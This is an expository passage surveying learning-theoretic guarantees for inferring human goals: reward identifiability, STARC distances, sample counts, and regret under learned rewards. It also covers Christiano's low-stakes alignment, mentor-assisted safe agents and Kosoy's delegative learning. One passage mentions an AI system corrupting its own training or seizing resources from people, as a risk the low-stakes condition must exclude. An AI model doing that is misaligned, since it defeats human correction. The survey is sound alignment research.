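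Evidence about how a person reaches a decision adds information that their policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a very strong hand after Bob bets confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a program, its code could show whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or to lose. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A human brain has no such names, so an observer would need further assumptions to interpret it.

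*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to an assumption that all these replies share, that the person has a reward function. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If he is right, a system that is uncertain about which reward function a person has is considering only false possibilities. A single score may still be a good enough approximation for parking a car, but there may be nothing for a learner to approximate when the choice is between, say, liberty and equality.

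## Bounding the error of an inferred goal

Inferring a goal becomes a statistical problem once someone supplies the assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour. We can then ask for a guarantee like Valiant's, that with probability at least 1 − δ the inferred reward function is within ε of the true one. The bank could start counting examples almost at once, because its records contained the right labels and the meaning of "error" was obvious. To infer a goal, someone must first choose a behavioural model, decide which reward functions count as the same goal, and find a way to measure the distance between different goals.

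### Choosing a behavioural model

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning use one of three behavioural models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses them together. The simplest model assumes that the person always takes an optimal action.

Another is the noisily rational model from the tea and coffee example, also called Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the total discounted reward the person would get by taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. The person chooses almost at random when β is close to zero, and the choices get closer to optimal as β grows.

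The remaining model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably. Skalse and Abate give a sensible case for this. Someone may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan. A person who allows for their own mistakes favours plans that still work when some actions go wrong, and the bonus roughly captures this preference.

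### Deciding which goals are the same

Two reward functions could count as the same goal if they have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order. Two people might both value thrillers at 10, while one values comedies at 9 and horror films at 0, and the other values comedies at 0 and horror films at 9. They have the same favourite, but a cinema that has no thrillers should offer the first person a comedy and the second a horror film.

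Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

The change to the reward in the café example was potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each situation and adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. In the example, γ was 0.9 and Φ was −10 for the café and 0 everywhere else. Over a whole course of action, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting situation, so every policy's total discounted reward changes by the same amount.

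The last change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. Suppose a bus is on time half the days. A reward of 2 for a punctual ride and 0 for a late one has the same average as a reward of 1 for any ride. A person would take the bus equally often under either reward function, so their choice to take it doesn't reveal whether they care about punctuality.

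If the person is noisily rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, the whole policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and this kind of redistribution, so it shows how the person ranks all policies in that environment. An optimal person's policy shows which actions are best but usually not how the others compare. Some noise therefore helps, because people who sometimes pick their second choice reveal what it is.

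### Measuring the distance between different goals

Euclidean distance is an obvious but poor measure. It squares the differences between the two sets of rewards, adds them up and takes the square root. The table shows the problem by comparing the reward function in its first row with several others, all for a single choice among tea, coffee and water.

| Tea, coffee, water | Standardised | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
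|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 2.8 | 1 |

The second row represents the same goal as the first on a different scale, and the last row represents the opposite goal. Yet the second row is more than twelve times as far from the first, in Euclidean distance, as the last row is.

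STARC distances (for "standardised reward comparison") avoid this by removing the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. The calculation first replaces each reward function with a standard version shared by all reward functions that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. For a single choice, this means subtracting the average reward. The calculation then divides each standard version by the overall size of its rewards, which removes differences of scale, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and Abate's main version takes half the Euclidean distance, so the distance always lies between 0 and 1.

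They prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, up to constant factors for a given environment. Any other distance with this property must agree with STARC up to constant factors. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret, under a strict definition of regret that covers every change of policy that is an improvement under the inferred reward function, not just a move to the best policy under that function. Someone who used the third row in place of the first would still serve tea when possible, but might replace coffee with water and lose half the range between the best drink and the worst. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a weaker definition of regret might permit a more lenient distance.

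This distance is closer to what matters for a goal than the bank's ε, because it measures how much a mistake could reduce the reward rather than how often mistakes happen.

These distances apply to one environment, and a small change to that environment can change them greatly. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1,000 when the bus is on time and −998 when it is late, and another person gets the reverse. If the bus is on time on half of all days, a ride is worth 1 on average to both, so they make the same choices. If it is on time on 51 percent of days, a ride is worth about 21 on average to the first person and −19 to the second.

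Skalse and Abate prove the general version. If the probabilities of outcomes change at all, any set of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the old environment contains pairs that are almost exact opposites in the new one, with distances as close to 1 as we like. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the person's actions have some effect on what happens next. Whichever reward function the learner picks from the set, another is at least about 0.5 away, so a preference for simple reward functions can't remove the problem.

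An assumption about the true reward function alone doesn't help either, since every reward function belongs to such a set. Limiting the size of every reward function that the person might have or the learner might infer would help, at least in the bus example. If rewards lie between 0 and 2, a one-percentage-point change in punctuality can change the value of a ride by at most 0.02. This is a restricted class in Valiant's sense, and Skalse and Abate leave a fuller study of such restrictions to later work.

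### Counting comparisons

Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee n times, and each choice is independent of the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate of choosing tea is off by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2e^(−2n × 0.05²). Setting this to 0.01 gives

n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1,059.7,

so 1,060 comparisons are enough to find the rate to within 0.05 with 99 percent confidence.

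If the person chose tea 73 percent of the time, the true rate is probably between 68 and 78 percent. Under the noisily rational model, β times the reward gap between tea and coffee equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate of choosing tea, so this product is probably between 0.75 and 1.27. If we know that β is 1, the gap has the same range.

If we don't know β, the gap could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1, or 0.1 with β = 10. All three predict the same choices, so even a billion comparisons would determine only the product of β and the gap. We can still learn the ratios of gaps from more data if the person is equally noisy in every comparison. If they also choose coffee over water 88 percent of the time, the gap between coffee and water is about twice the gap between tea and coffee, whatever β is. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies,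 so not knowing the scale does no harm when an assistant serves only this person.

Even with a known β, an accurate estimate of the rate doesn't always give an accurate estimate of the gap. If the person chooses tea in 97 percent of the observed choices, the true rate could be anywhere from 92 to 100 percent. With β = 1, the gap is at least 2.4 but has no upper limit.

A tiny gap causes the opposite difficulty. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.001, the person chooses tea 50.025 percent of the time if the gap favours tea and 49.975 percent of the time if it favours coffee. The two goals are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but Hoeffding's inequality requires about 42 million comparisons to tell them apart with 99 percent confidence, and a smaller gap would require more.

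So no single sample size works for every possible reward function, and PAC learning requires one that does. Skalse and Abate prove a related result: under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their reward functions are almost as far apart as possible. Their proof uses reward functions very close to zero, which they point out we could exclude by assuming a minimum size. In the example, if we assume a gap of at least about 0.2, then the rate is at least 5 percentage points away from 50 percent, so 1,060 comparisons are enough to learn which drink the person prefers.

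If we compare each of 99 drinks with tea and want all 99 rates right to within 0.05 at the same overall confidence, the union bound gives 1,979 comparisons per drink, or about 196,000 in total. Restricting the class of reward functions can reduce this number. In 2023, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao studied comparisons for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as sweetness and caffeine. Every comparison then provides evidence about the same few weights, even if it involves a drink that nobody has compared before.

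### Counting demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from demonstrations of a whole task. Since many reward functions fit any demonstrated policy, theorists often aim to recover the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour. An estimate of this set is accurate to within ε if every reward function in the true set is within ε of one in the estimate, and vice versa.

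Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found how many samples this takes. Their learner can put the environment into any situation, try any action and observe the result. For a task with S situations, A actions and H steps, the number of samples any learner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

(H³SA/ε²)(ln(1/δ) + S).

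Sampling every situation and action equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

For 100 situations, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the expression is about 4.2 billion, before any constant factor. Reducing δ to one in a million adds only 9 percent, but doubling the number of situations nearly quadruples the total. The extra S is presumably there because the learner must find out where each action leads, and any action could lead to any of the S situations. The bound is so large partly because the reward in each situation can be anything, much as the bank's unrestricted class allowed any labelling of its borrowers.

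Earlier results were less complete. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) derived a minimum number of samples that grows like S ln S. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), this was the field's first lower bound. Also in 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and co-authors gave the first upper bound for recovering the feasible set, for tasks that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards. In 2022, David Lindner and colleagues proposed AceIRL, which drops the assumption that the learner can jump to any situation, so the learner has to reach each one by acting in the environment.

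Often the learner can't act and has only a fixed set of recordings, which may contain no evidence about the results of some actions. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) explains that offline inverse RL then aims for two sets instead, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it. Lei Zhao, Mengdi Wang and Yu Bai also worked offline, and estimated a mapping that takes a description of how valuable each situation and action is and returns a compatible reward function. Its outputs together make up the feasible set.

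A much smaller number can be enough if the learner only has to see what the expert does. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, calculate how many demonstrations include every situation that the expert ever visits. If each of S situations appears in a demonstration with probability at least p, then

N = (1/p) ln(S/δ)

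demonstrations are enough. This is the formula for a finite list of rules, with situations in place of rules and p in place of ε. For 100 situations, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it gives 185. If one situation appears in only one demonstration in a thousand, it gives 9,211. A PAC learner could ignore a situation that rare, but a learner that must see them all can't, and it may not know p in advance.

A learner that chooses where to ask for a demonstration can measure its progress by its remaining uncertainty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to bound the number of questions. If the learner starts with 20 bits of uncertainty and each question removes at least 0.1 bits on average, it needs at most 200 questions. Until the learner has a policy that is probably good enough and stops, some question is always informative. The bound grows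 polynomially with the number of situations and actions and varies inversely with ε and δ. Inverse dependence on δ is much worse than the logarithmic dependence in the other formulas, but the paper doesn't claim that its bound is tight.

None of these guarantees reduces the ambiguity of the feasible set. With unlimited data the set could be estimated perfectly, but it would still contain useless answers, such as a reward of zero everywhere.

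### When the behavioural model is wrong

The bank's class could be slightly wrong without much harm, because the agnostic guarantee weakened only gradually. Skalse and Abate asked whether the same holds for behavioural models. They gave the learner the person's whole policy, so all errors came from the behavioural model. The table shows which mistakes each model tolerates, provided the learner has the right discount factor and outcome probabilities.

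| Assumed model | Ranking of all policies is still right | Optimal policies are still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never | Never |
| Noisily rational | If only β is wrong | If the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | If only α is wrong | If only α is wrong, and in some cases with no simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. A learner that assumes people are noisily rational can also find the best actions of people who aren't, as long as their most frequent action in each situation is optimal. But a learner that assumes people are optimal has to treat even an occasional mistake as one of the best actions.

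None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor. Suppose we alter a reward function by adding 1,000 for each day at the café and subtracting 910 for setting out. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 can't tell the altered version from the original, because the next day's bonus is worth 910 when the person sets out, and the two changes cancel. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the bonus is worth only 900, so the altered version makes each trip 10 worse. Multiplying both changes by 1,000 would make each trip 10,000 worse. However small the error in the discount factor, the STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions can reach 0.5, the distance between the first and third drinkers in the earlier table. The same is true of small errors about the probabilities of outcomes.

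Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The error is also likely in real applications. Under all three models, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each further day of delay, whereas a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop at first and a slower one later.

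As with the bus, the worst cases involve very large rewards that almost cancel, which real people may not have. The experiments in *Human irrationality* are more encouraging, because although wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate still conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, and suggest combining it with other sources of data. Their theorems show that a nearly correct behavioural model isn't enough to guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. A guarantee would also require limits on which reward functions are possible.

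### People who are still learning

In the film example, the person tried many genres before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure an observer's success in several ways, and the result depends on the measure.

The easiest aim is to pick films that the person would enjoy, which the observer can do by copying the person's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person loses at most f(T) over T films compared with always choosing the best genre, the observer loses at most f(T) + 1. It makes the same choices one film later, so its only extra loss comes from the first recommendation. If the person's choices also depend on the situation, the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

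Learning how much the person likes each genre is harder, and in general impossible. Someone who watches only thrillers may value them at 1 and everything else at 0, or may like all genres equally. Any estimate is wrong by at least half the distance between these two reward functions in one of the two cases, however many films the person watches.

If the person is noisily rational with a known β and gradually learns the true rewards, the observer can estimate those rewards, up to a constant, by dividing the logarithm of each genre's share of past choices by β. The estimate has some error because the number of choices is limited and because the person makes early mistakes about their own tastes. If the person's total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks to zero.

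Getting a small bound can still require a lot of data, because the bound also divides by the share of the rarest choice. Suppose there are three genres, each with a share of at least 10 percent, and β is 1. With 99 percent confidence, the error is at most about 1.2 after 10,000 films, which is larger than the gap between tea and coffee in the earlier example, and at most about 0.14 after a million. Most of the bound comes from the limited number of observed choices. The person's own learning contributes only about 0.1 after 10,000 films and 0.01 after a million.

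Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can predict the person's choice probabilities without this penalty for rare choices, but they haven't found one. They also note that the noisily rational model is hardly a realistic picture of limited rationality, because a person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action to choose exactly as it describes.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

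Less skilled demonstrators can add information about a goal. Poiani and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, combine an optimal expert with less skilled ones. The less skilled experts can rule out some reward functions that fit the optimal expert's behavior, but estimating the smaller set of remaining functions takes more samples. If these experts are close enough to optimal, sampling everything equally often is still the best strategy in the worst case.

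In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the expert is optimal. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit on how far that person's performance falls short of the best possible. The learner rejects every reward function under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit. The method needs no theory of how people make mistakes, and adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of remaining reward functions.

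A new demonstrator doesn't always shrink the set, however. Kim and colleagues guarantee that it does if the declared shortfall is small compared with the share of time the demonstrator spends on combinations of situation and action that nobody has demonstrated before. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations and the new one spends 20 percent of the time outside these, the guarantee requires a shortfall below 0.20/100 = 0.002. This limit is less strict than it looks because the rewards for all combinations add up to 1, so typical rewards are small too.

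One of the paper's two main guarantees applies when the demonstrators' behaviour, perhaps averaged across several demonstrators, is close to optimal. Suppose the average differs from the optimal policy 5 percent of the time, and the average declared shortfall is 0.02. By the paper's measure of distance, moving 5 percent of the time from one set of actions to another can change the total reward by at most 0.1. The optimal policy therefore falls at most 0.12 short of the best possible total under every surviving reward function. With 1,000 combinations of situation and action, the average reward is only 0.001, so 0.12 could still be a large loss.

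The other guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is near optimal, as long as, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator would fall further short under it than declared. Suppose one driver parks perfectly but always changes lanes badly, and another does the reverse. If the two skills matter equally, each driver earns half the possible reward, and someone correctly declares a shortfall of 50 percent for each. Under a reward function that rewards only bad parking, the first driver would earn nothing, a shortfall of 100 percent, so the learner rejects that function.

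But the learner can't rule out the exact opposite of the true goal from the two drivers alone, because each would still earn half the possible reward if the goal were to park and change lanes badly. A third driver does both things well three quarters of the time, with a declared shortfall of 25 percent. The learner can now reject the opposite goal because this driver would fall 75 percent short of it.

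Kim and colleagues also show that two standard methods can fail where theirs succeeds. One fits a maximum entropy model with a different noise level for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each method, they construct data on which its error stays above a fixed amount, even though their own error bound can be made as close to zero as they like. Both methods fit a single score to all the demonstrations together, which tends to assign high rewards to frequent actions, whether or not they are good. In experiments on small grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models, their method did better than the methods they compared it with.

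A reward function that assigns the same reward to everything is consistent with every declaration, so Kim and colleagues need additional steps to choose a useful one from the set. The declarations also have to be true, and the drivers' behaviour can't confirm them. If the goal were bad driving and someone declared a shortfall of 25 percent for the third driver, the learner would rule out the true goal and keep its opposite.

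## Getting from a nearly correct goal to acceptable behaviour

A small STARC distance between the learned and true reward functions guarantees low regret, but calculating that distance requires knowing the true reward function. Training data usually support a weaker claim, that the learned rewards are nearly right on average for actions like those in the data. That isn't enough for low regret, because an agent acting on the learned reward function looks for the action with the highest learned reward, not a typical one. An action's learned reward can be high because the action is good or because the learner has overestimated it.

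### One overestimated action

Suppose an assistant chooses among many actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best one is worth 0.9. One bad action is worth 0 but has a learned reward of 1, and it makes up 0.001 of the training distribution. The learned reward is exactly right for every other action. The mean error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. But an assistant that maximises the learned reward takes the bad action every time, so its regret is 0.9.

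Like the bank's rare borrower, the bad action is easy to miss. The probability that a sample of 1,000 examples doesn't include it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

In the PAC setting, the bank's rule doesn't affect who applies, so a rare mistake stayed rare. The assistant's own choices, however, turn a rare case into the only case. AISI lists a wrong reward signal and a shift in the inputs among the ways alignment can break down, and here the wrong reward signal causes the shift.

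Lukas Fluri and co-authors study this gap between error and regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that a small enough mean error does guarantee low regret in a given environment, if the training distribution includes every combination of situation and action. For a single choice the reason is simple. The assistant prefers a worse action to the best one only if its errors about the two add up to at least the difference between their true rewards. If every action has training probability at least p and the mean error is e, those two errors add up to at most e/p, so

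regret ≤ e/p.

In the example, e and p are both 0.001, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the mean error would have to be 0.0001 or less. The required accuracy depends on the probability of the rarest action, which can be extremely small. If a language model gives each of the 100 tokens in an answer a probability of 1 in 20, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰.

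Fluri and co-authors also prove that for any fixed mean error above zero, some training distributions allow high regret. If there are enough separate ways to behave badly, all of them allow it. With 1,000 bad actions, at least one has a training probability of 0.001 or less, however the designers collect the data. A learned reward function that is wrong only about that action has a mean error of at most 0.001 and can still rank that action first.

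An error limit that holds for every action is much safer than one that holds on average. If every action's learned reward is within 0.001 of its true reward, the assistant's choice is at most 0.002 worse than the best action.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

When developers train a language model on a reward function learned from people's judgments, they usually add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before this training. With the standard penalty, the new probability of each action is proportional to

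(its probability under the reference policy) × exp(learned reward / λ),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes the best action 10 percent of the time, the bad action 0.1 percent, and an ordinary action worth 0.5 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.54.

| Penalty weight λ | Takes the best action | Takes the bad action | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
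| None | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 40% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 2% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.56 |

A weight of 0.1 works well here, but choosing it requires some idea of how wrong the learned rewards are. Fluri and co-authors show that the mismatch persists even with such penalties. For instance, suppose learned rewards have no upper limit, and the bad action is ten times rarer and has a learned reward of 10. The mean error is still 0.001, but with a weight of 0.1 the assistant takes the bad action almost every time.

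Jessica Taylor's quantilization limits the damage more directly. As the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the agent picks at random from some top fraction of choices instead of taking the best. If the assistant picks from the top 10 percent of what the reference policy does, no action becomes more than ten times as frequent as it was under that policy, however wrong the scores are. In the example, the assistant takes the bad action 1 percent of the time and the best action 99 percent, for an average reward of 0.89. But a 1 percent chance is far too high if the bad action does irreparable harm.

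### When no single decision matters much

In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes conditions under which an average-error bound is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Under this condition, the overestimated action does little harm. The assistant takes it, people see the result, and retraining corrects the score. If the assistant makes 100 decisions before the correction takes effect, the total loss is 100 × 0.9 = 90, an average of 0.00009 per decision over a million decisions. A thousand such mistakes, one after another, would bring the average loss to only 0.09 per decision.

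In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected total value, assuming aligned decisions from then on. The system makes T decisions, and new data take effect after k of them. The goal is a total value within a constant times

ρk√T

of what an aligned system would achieve. With a million decisions and k = 100, this is 100,000ρ. If one decision can cost at most a hundred-millionth of everything at stake, the loss is at most about 0.1 percent of the total, ignoring the constant. If one decision can cost a thousandth, the bound is a hundred times everything at stake, so it guarantees nothing.

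Christiano's argument doesn't depend on future decisions resembling past ones. Because ρ already counts the lasting effects of a decision, the total loss is the sum of the losses from separate decisions, and online learning can bound such sums for any sequence of cases. Gradient descent has a bound of the required form when the loss function is convex, which means that training can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound anyway. His heuristic argument is that whatever stops training from finding the best model should limit aligned and unaligned models alike. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the true value of a decision whose results take years to appear, so the system can only do as well as an aligned one in expectation.

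The low-stakes condition is demanding because it requires, for example, that no AI system can corrupt its own training or seize resources from people before retraining changes its behaviour. Meeting the condition removes the problem of rare disasters, but a system still needs a good objective to be safe. Christiano imagines a world in which any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, the situation can still deteriorate gradually, because retraining corrects only the mistakes that the training objective penalises. One reader of the post later judged this part of alignment mostly solved in practice, but named no particular experiments.

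Christiano saw catastrophes as the other part of the problem, and wrote that he didn't quite know how to formulate it.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, in that round. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all rounds. The agent never observes these probabilities, because in the real world one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened.

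Ordinary regret bounds are too weak for this problem. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in each of T rounds is 1/√T. The average risk shrinks to zero as T grows, but with 10,000 rounds the risk is 1 percent per round, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all rounds minus the agent's chance, and require this difference to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

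The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations, so Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". They represent each situation as a point with n numerical features. If the agent takes the action that the mentor would take in a situation at distance r from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × r, for some constant L.

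Their first theorem shows that this assumption isn't enough. Any method that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

To see why, suppose each situation is a number from 0 to 1, and split that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 at its centre, which satisfies local generalization with L = 1. Learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose the agent faces a million random situations and asks for help 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. The average risk of a wrong action is only 1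 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 is about 1 in 77,000.

This is the shattering argument again, with one point in each section. The mentor's policy could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies. The proof uses more sections when there are more rounds, so the VC dimension has no limit. The agent therefore needs a restricted class of policies that contains the mentor's.

The second theorem gives two sufficient conditions. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the mistakes that an adversary can force, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are "smooth", meaning that no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With d for the relevant dimension, the regret is then at most a constant times

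(dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T

(leaving out σ under the Littlestone condition), and the share of rounds with questions also approaches zero.

The agent runs a standard online learner that predicts the mentor's action, and it asks for help at random times to keep training the learner. It also compares the current situation with earlier ones where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the action the learner now predicts. If none of them is close enough, it asks for help again. The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk from each mistake.

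Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues show that without it, an agent can't succeed with limited help, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth situations. It is an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the situations.

The guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

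### Heaven or Hell

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which before it tries one.

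Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then looks successful, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same place and let each follow its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret includes almost all the reward it could have earned.

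Under the assumptions of the earlier positive theorem, with local generalization now applied to where actions lead, they prove that total regret is at most a constant times

L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ),

where the 1/σ term again applies only to smooth situations. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Average regret and the share of rounds with questions therefore both approach zero, so the agent earns almost as much as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

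The proof separates the harm of ending up in worse situations than the mentor from the harm of choosing worse actions once there. The second is similar to regret in ordinary online learning. To limit the first, the proof treats the chance of drifting away from the situations the mentor would reach as the risk of catastrophe, which the earlier theorem bounds.

However, the agent may need help for a very long time. If we ignore everything in the bound except the power of T, an agent that describes situations by one feature would ask for help in about 3 percent of a million rounds. With ten features, it would ask in 53 percent, and it would take 10²² rounds to bring that down to 10 percent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts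 to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

Their agent avoids the overestimated action because it relies on the mentor's actions instead of a learned reward function. As a result, it isn't guaranteed to perform better than the mentor.

### Delegation and traps

An earlier method, from Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), lets the agent hand over any decision to an advisor and still do better than that advisor. The paper is part of her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and use it for AI safety. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo explains that mathematical precision is appealing because everyone can discuss what it means for a machine to have goals, but the question is too vague to answer in that form.

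Guarantees in the agenda are usually regret bounds. If the reward function represents what people want, a small regret means that the agent does nearly as well by their standards as any agent could. The bound has to hold in every environment the agent considers possible, not just on average, because people live in only one of them. It should also show how fast the agent learns, because the agent must learn human values in a practical amount of time. A proof reduces the problem to checking its assumptions, so Kosoy doesn't expect it to bring certainty. Even a provably secure protocol fails if someone chooses a password that is easy to guess.

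The usual regret bounds assume there are no traps, meaning states from which the agent can never recover the lost reward. With delegation, the bounds instead require that the advisor never enters a trap and, in every situation, has at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to their current probabilities and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action can't lead into a trap, so the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates the decision to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. It discards hypotheses as they become improbable.

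An advisor who picks at random among ten harmless actions satisfies both conditions. An agent that copied this advisor would do no better than chance, but Kosoy's agent can learn which action gives the most reward.

If the agent plans over a horizon of h steps, its average regret shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/4), while the number of delegations grows only in proportion to h^(1/4). But the other factors in the bound are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, the advisor takes the best action just over 10 percent of the time, and a non-fatal mistake loses about one step's reward. Ignoring a constant factor that Kosoy doesn't calculate, the regret bound then falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 645 billion steps. The result also requires that the number of states be finite and that one of the agent's hypotheses be true.

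### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The last requirement is unrealistic. A computer can't hold an exact model of a world that contains the computer, or of another agent that is modelling the computer. In the bank example, agnostic learning solved the corresponding problem by comparing the learner with the best rule in the class. Kosoy notes that much less is known about this problem in reinforcement learning, and her main proposal for it is infra-Bayesianism.

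A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which makes predictions about some things and leaves others open. The set is convex, so it includes every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set.

For example, suppose the bank's hypothesis is that between 2 and 6 percent of a certain group will default, and it doesn't predict where in that range the rate will be or how it will change. A loan earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 100 otherwise, and a bond earns 3. At a 6 percent default rate, the loan earns 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4 on average, so the bank lends. The real rate may depend on things the bank could never model, but the bank will earn at least 3.4 per loan on average if the rate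 stays in that range.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) measures regret differently, by comparing the learner with one that knows the true hypothesis but not which distribution in the credal set an adversary will pick. The bank's benchmark is therefore 3.4, even if defaults stay at 2 percent and lending earns 7.8. This benchmark is easier to reach than the best result in hindsight, but the learner still has to find out which credal set is right.

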